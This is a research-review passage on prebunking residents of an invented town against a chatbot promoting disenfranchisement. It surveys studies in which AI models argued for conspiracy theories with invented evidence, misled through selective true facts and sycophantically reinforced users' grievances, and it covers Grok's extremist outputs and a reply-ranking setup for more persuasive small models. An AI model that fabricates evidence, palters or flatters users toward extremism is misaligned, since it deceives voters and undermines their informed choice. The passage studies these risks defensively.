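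The frame also has the same structure as a prebunk, because it warns the resident that experts will object and supplies a reply before the resident hears the objection. Some evidence suggests that inoculation can work in favor of a conspiracy theory. A 2023 systematic review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, describes a study that gave people arguments for a conspiracy theory before they saw conspiratorial content. This raised their belief by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a medium effect. Arguments against the theory had mixed results when they came second. A town that waits until after the chatbot has spoken may therefore be addressing residents who are already prepared to resist its arguments.

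### An endorsement nobody can check

A resident who fully accepts the frame should stop listening to experts. If experts say the same thing whether or not a claim is true, their support is no more informative than their opposition. Claiming that experts secretly support the plan avoids this problem by separating what they think from what they say in public.

The claim that experts secretly agree could be more powerful than the frame. Suppose experts privately agree with 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Learning that they privately agreed with the plan would raise the resident's belief from 20% to 69%. But the resident has learned only that a chatbot says they agree, and a speaker who wants to win the argument could say that whether or not it's true. If the chatbot would make the claim either way, the resident's belief should stay at 20%.

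People may not discount such endorsements enough. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which used two survey experiments, argues that statements by unnamed officials can increase public support for military action because people infer that it will succeed. This is one of the closer parallels to the chatbot's anonymous political scientists. But those experts may not exist, whereas an unnamed official has normally spoken to a reporter who knows who they are.

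### Inoculation against fake experts

Researchers have tested prebunks against a related trick, in which people without relevant expertise dispute a scientific consensus. The best-known example of this trick is a petition that claimed to show tens of thousands of American scientists rejecting human-caused global warming. In 2017, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker wrote a prebunk that explained how the tobacco industry had used "fake experts" to cast doubt on the risks of smoking, and warned that others were doing the same with climate change. The prebunk made climate misinformation less influential among strong supporters of free markets, the people most inclined to accept it.

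In 2017, van der Linden and colleagues also reported positive results for inoculation against climate misinformation, but a 2022 German replication of the Cook experiment found almost no effect. The researchers thought most participants might already have held accurate beliefs.

Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, repeated the test with 3,007 Americans, split almost evenly between the parties. The inoculation group read the tobacco text, with added warnings about climate change and genetically modified food, and the control group read about an airline. Everyone then chose among headlines, some citing relevant experts and others citing people such as "Americans with University Degrees in Science". Finally, each participant read a misleading petition about either climate change or genetically modified food.

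The inoculation raised the share of people who picked a reliable headline from 63.6% to 73.4% on climate change and from 57.3% to 61.3% on modified food. This was mostly because people avoided the fake experts. Their interest in the reliable headlines hardly changed, except that it fell for one saying that 90 Nobel laureates considered modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suspect that people took the laureates for fake experts, which is somewhat reasonable, since a prize in physics does not make someone an expert on crops.

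The inoculation did not reliably protect people's beliefs, even though 92.8% of inoculated participants could correctly name the fake-expert tactic at the end. On a four-point scale, the petitions made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points on climate change and 0.12 on modified food. Accuracy fell somewhat less in the inoculated group, but the difference could be due to chance.

This lesson would probably help less against a claim that experts secretly agree. The tobacco text teaches people to ask whether someone is a real expert, and a resident can ask that about a farmer or a "holistic nutritionist". Political scientists are real experts on voting, but the chatbot gives no sign that they hold the view, so the resident needs to ask what its claim is based on.

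Neither the fake-expert text nor the five technique videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues mentions the forbidden-truth frame, so their results are indirect evidence at best. Some evidence suggests that people can give up the belief that someone is hiding the truth. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), some participants talked with a language model meant to debunk conspiracy theories about the second attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Their odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people were about half those of the control group. However, the study tested debunking rather than prebunking, and it covered only one event.

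### Some suppressed claims are true

One objection to any prebunk against this rhetoric is that the chatbot's claim is sometimes true. People do hide their real views, as Hahl and colleagues assume in their account of the demagogue. Rosenblum and colleagues describe a study in which people overestimated how many others supported affirmative action, especially when they thought support was the politically correct position.

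Belief in cover-ups may also reflect experience. *Free from conspiracies* (2025) links belief in conspiracy theories to a lack of freedom in society, and proposes that restrictions provoke reactance and anger. A simpler possibility is that governments in less free countries do hide things, and people there have learned to suspect it.

Dick Heuer, a reader of Richey's article, objected that preferring secret information is a bias only if that information is no better than public information. Travers and colleagues accept that it sometimes is better. Teaching people that forbidden views are false would therefore help anyone with real power to censor.

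A prebunk can teach people which evidence to ask for. Real suppression tends to leave traces, such as a named person who lost a post or a withdrawn report. Anonymous surveys are especially useful because they remove the motive that the chatbot says experts have for hiding their views. If political scientists reject heritage-weighted voting even when nobody can trace their answers, fear for their jobs no longer explains the rejection. In the invented example, that result would restore the original assumption about how often experts deny true claims, and the resident's belief would fall from 20% back to about 3%. If the survey showed widespread private support, the resident should take that seriously.

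The lesson also has to separate two questions that the frame runs together. Somebody may have suppressed a claim, and the claim may still be wrong. Proof of censorship in Tarnbridge would only return the resident to 20%, and the plan would still need evidence of its own. A prebunk along these lines, which nobody has tested, could use the car dealer from earlier:

> Someone may tell you that experts privately support a plan they oppose in public. People do sometimes hide their opinions, so it's worth asking how the speaker knows. A car dealer who says mechanics secretly think brakes are useless should be able to name one who does, or show you an anonymous survey of mechanics. Otherwise, you have only the dealer's word. Even if someone has silenced the mechanics, you still need a reason to think brakes are useless.

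This takes more effort than following a slogan, and a resident in a hurry may remember only to be suspicious. The reaction to the Nobel laureates shows how a lesson about one kind of dubious authority can reduce trust in more reliable authorities.

### When the prebunk looks like the suppression

The people most open to the frame are also the least likely to trust a prebunk from the town hall. The chatbot has told them that the authorities silence anyone who supports the plan, and now the authorities are warning them about its supporters. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) argues that inoculation may fail or backfire with people who distrust the authority behind it, but does not test this. The results from Hahl and colleagues are consistent with this argument, since the taboo-breaker appealed only to people with a grievance against the establishment.

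Karlsson, Mäki and colleagues (2024) tried to inoculate people against reactance itself in *Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication*. They recruited 710 people in Finland through Facebook and asked them to imagine an epidemic of "green fever". Participants read a leaflet that put low, medium or high pressure on them to accept a fictitious vaccine. Some first read a warning that the leaflet might seem to limit their freedom. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, the warning also included the line "Try not to let this affect your judgment" and a suggestion that the message might be good even if it made them angry.

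The warning did not reduce people's anger and frustration at the leaflet. People who were prone to reactance remained less willing to accept the vaccine, especially under high pressure. Some results suggested that the warning did harm, because participants who had read it were more likely than others to become less willing to accept the vaccine after reading about it. Karlsson and colleagues note that similar warnings had worked on other health topics, and suggest that people may see this one as manipulative because vaccination is so politicised and some countries have made it compulsory.

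The trial is an imperfect guide to Tarnbridge. Its text contained no refuted example, so it was closer to forewarning than to a full prebunk. It also asked people to lower their resistance to a persuasive message, whereas a prebunk against the chatbot asks them to raise it. Reactance might then help, since Braddock found that inoculated people directed their reactance at extremist propaganda. The Finnish result still suggests that a town hall can't remove residents' resentment by telling them to ignore it.

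The messenger may matter more. In experiments by Worchel and colleagues, objections to a speech were least likely to backfire when they came from a group people liked. For residents who distrust the town hall, a respected member of an old family might be a better source than the town clerk, particularly one with nothing to gain from the newcomers' votes.

The town can also avoid acting like a censor, for example by printing the case for heritage-weighted voting in the official referendum leaflet, in its supporters' own words, beside a plain description of the plan and a reply. Some residents will read the argument there for the first time and like it. But a prebunk has to include an example of the argument anyway, and residents who read it in the town's own leaflet have good evidence that people in Tarnbridge are allowed to make it.

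## How AI systems persuade, and what they add to this rhetoric

A chatbot, unlike the speakers in the research on bans, secrets and taboos, can answer every question a resident asks, immediately and at length. Researchers have tested whether this is enough to convince people that someone is hiding the truth, but they used conspiracy theories, not policies like the one in Tarnbridge.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

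*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 continued. They then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. In three of the experiments, the model was also allowed to invent evidence. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

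These experiments come fairly close to the forbidden-truth frame, since every conspiracy theory holds that somebody is concealing something. But they did not compare versions with and without the frame, or involve euphemisms or plans to take away anyone's rights.

Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Confidence in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, but the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Very large changes were more common toward the truth. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The misleading chatbot mostly made people somewhat more confident in the theory, which could still be enough to change the result of a close referendum.

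Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with the half of them who already believed. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Study 2 found similar ratings. However, the paper is inconsistent, because in its pooled analysis of all four studies, participants rated the chatbot that argued against the theories better.

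In both studies, people thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. A resident's sense of whether a chatbot is slanted may therefore be unreliable.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, and participants' confidence in it rose by 11.9 points. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour.

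Everyone the chatbot had misled received a correction before leaving, which lowered that participant's confidence to 10%. Participants read that the chatbot might have lied to them, then talked to a second chatbot, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. In Study 1, the correction lowered confidence by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, confidence fell by 15.4 points and also ended below its starting level.

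So beliefs that a chatbot has just created are not especially hard to correct. But the correction came within minutes, from a source that had access to the first chatbot's exact claims. The Tarnbridge town clerk doesn't have transcripts of residents' private chats and would have to guess which claims to correct.

### Telling the model to be truthful

Study 3 had 818 participants and used the standard GPT-4o again, but the instructions now required accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in the case for the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in confidence shrank to 4.55 points. The model's arguments against the theory were about as effective as before, lowering confidence by 10.98 points. Costello and colleagues did not register this experiment separately in advance and treat its results as exploratory.

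Part of the improvement came from the model failing to support the theory. This happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support it, often because it started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered confidence by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

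It managed this largely by *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. In Tarnbridge, a paltering chatbot might point out that turnout has fallen since the new estate went up, that newcomers vote less often than the old families, and that last year's budget passed by eleven votes. All of this could be true, but the chatbot leaves out that turnout fell just as much in the neighbouring towns, which had no new estates.

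The earlier calculation about expert denials can be extended to show why this works. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the plan would be good for the town, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Suppose also that each fact the chatbot mentions is 1.2 times as likely to be true if the plan is good as if it is bad. One such fact hardly matters, since it raises the resident's belief to 23%. Ten of them, if they are independent of one another, multiply the odds by 1.2 ten times:

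0.25 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 1.55

Odds of 1.55 to 1 correspond to a belief of about 61%. This reasoning would be sound if the ten facts had come up at random, but the chatbot chose them. If it could have found ten facts that supported a bad plan equally well, the list is not evidence for the plan, and the resident should stay at 20%.

This also suggests how a list of facts and the forbidden-truth frame could work together. The frame gives people a way to dismiss the experts' objections but few reasons to favour the plan, and the list supplies those reasons.

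### Differences between newer models

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used four models that were among the most capable at the time, with their developers' normal safeguards. All had permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when their instructions were to argue for the conspiracy theory. (Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through.)

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Its supporting claims that were false | Change in confidence |
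|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so people who talked to it became less confident in the theory it was supposed to promote. The other three models could also argue effectively for the truth, lowering confidence by 17 to 25 points when instructed to argue against the theory.

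Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro and shifted people's views at least as much. Making more false claims doesn't seem to have helped Gemini persuade people much, although the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

The developers have all released newer models since, so the table describes early 2026 and can't show which chatbot to trust now. It still shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that others had not done so.

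Whether a model refuses to persuade also depends on the topic. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories nearly every time. A request to promote "heritage-weighted voting" sounds like a request about electoral reform, so a model that refuses openly extreme requests might well accept it. The euphemism would then work against the model's safeguards as well as on the resident, though neither study tested this.

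Study 4 also asked people to write a mock social media post about the theory, before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. A chatbot that argued against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. A chatbot that argued for the theory made people believe it more, but they were reluctant to say so in public. The share willing to post in its favour rose by almost 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, which could be chance, and did not reliably change with Gemini 3 Pro.

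This is good for social media but less so for Tarnbridge's elections, because people vote in secret. A town that monitored local posts for signs of the chatbot's influence could miss most of that influence.

Costello and colleagues found that political views made no reliable difference to how far a chatbot shifted people's beliefs. People who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, while frequent users of AI shifted less. The sample left out firm believers and firm sceptics, so a chatbot might not shift their beliefs by similar amounts.

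### Many claims matter more than personal tailoring

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that chatbots persuade by more ordinary means than the commonly feared one, learning a person's weaknesses and exploiting them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

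The researchers tried giving the models personal information in several ways. The simplest was to tell the model what the participant thought and why. The most elaborate used age, gender, party and other details to train a system that picked the most persuasive reply. These methods increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

Instructions to use facts and evidence added far more. Models given them moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that human campaigners regard highly, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

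Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims. Across the eight styles of argument they tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The instruction also lowered the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%.

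The falsehoods do not appear to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce dozens of facts runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones, which persuade about as well because listeners can't check them at that speed.

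In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

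These findings are a problem for prebunks that teach people to recognise rhetoric. Suppose a video has taught the residents of Tarnbridge to notice forbidden truths, secret agreement and pleasant names. A chatbot could avoid all three, describe the plan in plain words, and give 25 figures about turnout, school budgets and how long people stay in town. The residents would find none of the tricks they had learned about, and might even take that as a sign that the chatbot was being fair.

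Rhetoric may still matter, though. None of the eight styles tested was a forbidden-truth frame or a secret-consensus claim, so the study doesn't show how much those devices add. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, leaving more than half unexplained. The devices may also stop people from checking the claims with someone who would know.

A lesson about volume might be simple enough to teach. A resident could ask the chatbot for an equally long list against the plan, or ask what the plan's opponents would list. Either request would address the error in the calculation above, where the resident forgets that someone chose the facts. But people might not remember to ask in the middle of a long conversation.

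All of this evidence comes from experiments with people who had agreed to take part. Participants in the election studies also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot outside a survey. A resident who asks one quick question about the charter would get far fewer than 25 claims in reply.

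### How extreme answers reach users

The models in these experiments were following instructions. A resident might also get an extreme answer because their own prompts drew it out, or because of how the company trained or instructed the model, and these cases need different defences.

An operator can build a persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a leading AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the chatbot's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The safeguards that made GPT-5.2 refuse do not protect against an operator who runs a different model.

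Prebunking fits this case best. Somebody really is trying to mislead the residents, and a warning can say who might do so and why.

It fits less well when a user brings a grievance and the chatbot goes along with it. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined such conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, with both general chatbots and companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. ISD is concerned that many of these systems are *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that users come to trust and depend on them.

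Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of ISD's conversations with chatbots. In one, the companion chatbot Nomi conceded more and more over ten exchanges about the harm feminism supposedly does to men, and finally said it would no longer defend feminism. In the other, a user's fears about crime by migrants led Arya, a chatbot from the company Gab, to recommend buying guns and forming a patrol of white men. The Arya example also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility, since the user raised the subject but the company chose how to build the chatbot that gave this answer.

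In a sycophantic conversation, there may be nobody trying to change the user's mind, which leaves no one to warn the user about. A resident who resents the newcomers might complain about them to an AI for an hour, hear agreement each time, and finish with a plan to take away their votes that feels like the resident's own idea. That resident would have little reason to feel the threat that McGuire's theory relies on.

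No one else is likely to step in either. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against online extremism, warns in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026) that private conversations with AI have fewer checks and balances than other platforms.

According to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, only one confirmed case had ended in political violence as of December 2025, although a French court was considering another that might be similar. In the confirmed case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a companion chatbot had encouraged him.

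More recent attacks raise the somewhat different concern that chatbots may help people plan violence. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice recount that the person who carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI did not alert the local police, although its safety team had recommended it. Helping someone plan an attack is at least as serious as persuading them to want one, but a prebunk could only protect against the persuasion.

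The best-known examples of extreme output from a company's own product come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message.

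In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The company said the update had made Grok echo extremist views in users' posts, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. Among the instructions xAI identified as the cause was one to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company had thus instructed its product to adopt a pose close to that of the senator in the experiments by Rosenblum and colleagues.

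Grok made these remarks in public, so thousands of people saw them and complained within hours. The same instructions in a private chatbot could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The remarks were also crude, and a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler is much easier to recognise as extreme than one that recommends heritage-weighted voting.

Less obvious slants can come from training. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, a study of Islamic and non-Islamic chatbots, found that every chatbot rejected jihadism but that their descriptions of Islamism differed. In the election experiments, the models were unevenly inaccurate even though they had been instructed to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information the models have learned. In such a case the company may not know about the slant, and nobody can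 warn the public about it in advance.

### A benchmark for conversations about grievances

Most safety tests in this area measure whether a chatbot will help with an attack or write propaganda. The Christchurch Call Foundation and the Canadian organisation Digital Public Square built the Elevate benchmark to test chatbots at an earlier stage, when someone is still forming a motive. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, about its test of 11 chatbots.

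The test begins with messages that a vulnerable person might send. The designers base them on research into real extremist material. A panel, which includes people who help others leave extremist movements, checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation. Windeler and Rice stress the conversation's length because safeguards can weaken and sycophancy can grow as the exchange goes on.

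Some simulated users want information, and the chatbot should notice when a full answer would be dangerous. Others express a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. These are separate skills, because a chatbot that refuses every request for a manifesto might still agree, one message at a time, that a whole group of people is to blame for a user's problems.

Judges sometimes disagree about the line between venting and danger, so a chatbot fails a scenario when most of them judge that it failed. Rice told Jankowicz that the foundation expects to refine these boundaries. The designers also compare AI judges' verdicts with those of the human experts, which they treat as the standard.

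Elevate uses simulated users, which have no beliefs to change, so it can show how a chatbot behaves but not how far a real person's views would move. It also focuses on radicalisation to violence. The Tarnbridge plan would disenfranchise people through paperwork, using a list of addresses, and a chatbot could promote it politely and at length without endorsing violence. Testing for that would require scenarios about rights as well as violence, and judges who restate each policy in plain words before scoring it.

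### Cost, objections and false crowds

Human persuaders can use every device in the Tarnbridge answer. A chatbot mainly changes how many people one persuader can talk to. The newest models that Costello and colleagues tested wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120. The model's share is roughly 3,400 *tokens*, the pieces of words by which companies charge for AI. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that text would cost about five cents per conversation, or about $500 for 10,000 residents. Hidden reasoning and rereading the conversation would add to the bill, while running a small model on the operator's own computer would reduce it. A canvasser who spent ten minutes with each resident would need almost 1,700 hours.

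A chatbot can answer a teacher's objection about school funding and then a lawyer's about the constitution without preparing for either, as a human canvasser would have to. Answering objections is different from tailoring a message to someone's age or party, which added little in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Some of that advantage may come from answering objections, and some probably comes from length, since the average conversation lasted nine minutes and had room for many more claims.

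Ready answers to objections are a problem for a prebunk that refutes a fixed list of arguments, as McGuire's single-session experiment suggested. A resident who tells the chatbot "I read that this is only a trick to take away votes" reveals the prebunk's main point, and the chatbot can adjust its next answer.

An operator can also run many accounts at once. Hackenburg and colleagues mention coordinated fake accounts as one possible use of small persuasive models. In Tarnbridge, forty accounts on the town forum might each mention a cousin at a university who privately supports the plan. The stories would seem to come from forty witnesses, but if one operator wrote them all, they are no stronger evidence than a single story. The experiments by Costello, Hackenburg, Lin and their colleagues all had one person talk with one chatbot, so they don't show how much more persuasive many fake accounts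 would be.

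## Trials of prebunking against extremist and conspiracy propaganda

None of the experiments on AI persuasion or the trials of prebunking against extremism tested prebunking against an AI persuader. In the prebunking trials, participants read a text, watched a video or looked at someone else's messages, none of which could answer an objection. These trials are still a better guide to Tarnbridge than McGuire's essays on health, because they test prebunking against views that could lead people to harm others.

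### Left-wing and right-wing propaganda

In June 2018, the communication researcher Kurt Braddock recruited 357 people in the United States through an online survey. Each read propaganda from either a left-wing or a right-wing extremist group. Most first read an inoculation message, which warned that someone would try to persuade them and had often succeeded with other people. The message also gave them ways to answer the group's claims. The control group read only the propaganda.

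Braddock (2018), in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, reports that inoculated readers gave the group an average credibility score of 46.8, against 56.5 in the control group. Their intention to support the group was also lower, at 35.4 against 45.0. (Braddock's separate figures for two versions of the message imply an average nearer 33, so the gap in support may be slightly larger.)

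Braddock also looked at how the message worked. Inoculated people argued against the propaganda more as they read it (4.09 versus 3.34). They were also slightly angrier, but that difference could be due to chance. Braddock treats counter-arguing and anger as the two parts of reactance. People who showed more reactance or found the group less credible were less willing to support it. Once Braddock accounted for reactance and credibility, inoculation had no separate effect on support.

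This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't establish it. Braddock randomly assigned who read the inoculation message, but not who felt reactance or lost faith in the group. Someone who already dislikes extremists will probably argue with their propaganda, distrust them and refuse to support them, even if none of these reactions causes the others.

If Braddock is right, this kind of prebunk may work less well against a chatbot, because both reactions depend on people noticing that someone is trying to persuade them. Braddock's participants could see that a group wanted their support, so they could decide to distrust it. The Tarnbridge chatbot seems only to answer the resident's question, and no movement is asking the resident to join. A prebunk would first have to explain that such an answer can be an attempt to persuade.

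Who delivered the warning made no measurable difference. Intentions to support the group averaged 32.6 among participants whose warning seemed to come from a researcher and 33.8 among those whose warning seemed to come from a former extremist. A town may therefore not need a former supporter of heritage-weighted voting to present its prebunk. But neither messenger resembles a town hall accused of silencing people, so the trial doesn't show whether distrustful residents would listen to the town clerk. In *Vaccinating Against Hate* (2019), the published article on the trial, Braddock also reports that the propaganda's ideology didn't change how inoculation worked.

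### One lesson for opposite ideologies

Braddock's messages rebutted the specific claims that participants were about to read. Lewandowsky and Yesilada point out that the protection might therefore have been narrow, and a town that relied on such messages would need a new one for every ideology. In their own trial, everyone in the inoculation group watched the same animation. It explained three techniques that the researchers had found in extremist YouTube videos: hasty generalisation, appeals to emotion, and polarisation, which exaggerates the differences between groups. The animation used hypothetical examples and never mentioned Islam.

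Participants then watched either an Islamophobic video or a radical-Islamist one. Agreement averaged 2.67 on a six-point scale among those who had seen the animation and 2.92 among those who hadn't, and the animation worked about equally well against both videos. A prebunk like this could therefore be used without taking sides. In Tarnbridge, the same lesson could prepare residents for a campaign against the newcomers and for one against the old families.

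This was an easier test of whether the lesson transfers than it appears, however, because Lewandowsky and Yesilada wrote the scripts for both extremist videos and built them around the three techniques in the animation. The trial shows that a lesson can carry over from one ideology to another, but it didn't test whether a lesson can carry over from one technique to another. The scripts also contained a smaller share of negative emotional words than the real extremist videos they analysed. A polite chatbot might use none of the three techniques, and the earlier trial on scientific racism is a reason not to assume that a prebunk works equally well against subtle and blatant messages.

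Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. After five minutes learning about misleading rhetoric, people might give a low rating to whatever video comes next. Lewandowsky and Yesilada think this is unlikely, because in other research inoculation helped people tell true content from false. But they can't rule it out, because their trial didn't include an honest video to test whether people would rate that too harshly as well.

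An Australian project compared a "broad-spectrum" prebunk about misinformation, which had no racist content, with a "targeted" one about racist misinformation. Western Sydney University's *Data from the Emerging vectors and sources of racism* (2026) reports that 2,001 adults took part in March 2025. The researchers examined whether participants could identify misinformation and resist sharing it, and whether they noticed racism and inaccurate portrayals of racial groups.

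The CRIS Consortium, which published the findings, considers the overall benefit clear, but the targeted lesson sometimes worked better, as noted in the discussion of euphemisms. Neither lesson worked well against some stories, especially those about "African gangs", which Australian media had repeated so often that participants took the repetition as a sign of reliability. Some treated hearing a story again as a way of checking it. This is a particular concern with AI because one operator with forty accounts can produce the repetition. A prebunk for Tarnbridge might therefore need to include a warning that hearing a claim often is no evidence for it.

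### Messages from a recruiter

In *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) tested *Radicalise*, a game about the conversations with members that often precede joining an extremist group. The player becomes "Chief Recruitment Officer" of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, an absurd organisation that wants to destroy the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. Over about 15 minutes, the player picks out a vulnerable person on social media, gains their trust, isolates them from friends and family, and pushes them to commit a crime for the cause.

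The designers cast the player as the recruiter partly to avoid reactance. Addressing players as potential terrorists might offend them, whereas playing the recruiter lets them discover how one could approach someone like them.

The trial had 291 participants in the United Kingdom, of whom 135 played *Radicalise* and 156 played *Tetris*. Before and after the game, they rated how manipulative the sender was in each of six invented WhatsApp conversations. They also read ten short profiles and judged how vulnerable each person was to recruitment. The table gives the average ratings after the game, on seven-point scales.

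| What participants rated | *Tetris* | *Radicalise* |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness of the recruiters' messages | 5.64 | 6.22 |
| Vulnerability of people with risk factors | 4.28 | 5.11 |
| Vulnerability of people without them | 2.34 | 2.16 |

The first two differences are large for this field, at 0.71 and 0.81 standard deviations. The third could be due to chance, which suggests that the players had not simply started to see everyone as a potential recruit. The study had no such check for the messages, because all six were manipulative. A player who had become suspicious of every WhatsApp conversation would have scored as well as one who had learned what to look for.

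The researchers also excluded 13 people who couldn't supply the code shown at the end of *Radicalise*. The *Tetris* players only had to keep playing until a button appeared. The *Radicalise* group may therefore have lost more of its careless participants, which would make the game look somewhat more effective than it is.

Of these trials, this one most resembles a chatbot conversation. A companion chatbot that flatters a lonely user and slowly replaces their friends would do much of what the game describes, whether or not anyone designed it to. But the participants read a stranger's conversation after a researcher had asked them to look for manipulation. Manipulation is much harder to notice when the messages are addressed to you and come from someone you have grown to like. Saleh and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether players' beliefs changed or whether players would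 resist a real extremist group.

The same research programme later took the game to post-conflict Iraq, where recruitment is a far more real threat than it is for most British survey volunteers. Roozenbeck, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver, in *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, list several reasons why success in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary life: results often fail to replicate in the Global South, few designers adapt their materials to the audience, and researchers don't know enough about why some people refuse to take part. The British trial paid volunteers £2.09 to finish the game, so it is weak evidence of whether a suspicious teenager would choose to play.

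### A film about a hidden plot

Conspiracy theories resemble the chatbot's claim that someone is suppressing the truth more closely than most extremist propaganda does. *Loose Change* is a well-known film promoting the theory that the US government orchestrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024) showed a 30-minute excerpt of the film to 319 university students, 171 in the United States and 148 in Finland.

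Before the film, some students read a one-page essay warning that they might see a compelling film that would make them rethink what they knew about the attacks. The essay then disputed the theory's facts and logic. The other students read a page about the history of sushi. After the half-hour film, those who had read the inoculation essay were less favourable to the film's claim by a little under half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for one page of text.

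The essay worked about equally well in Finland and the United States, even though Finnish schools teach media literacy from preschool onwards and Finns trust their news media far more than Americans do. By contrast, Bessarabova and colleagues mention a test of inoculation against climate change denial in twelve countries that found almost no protection.

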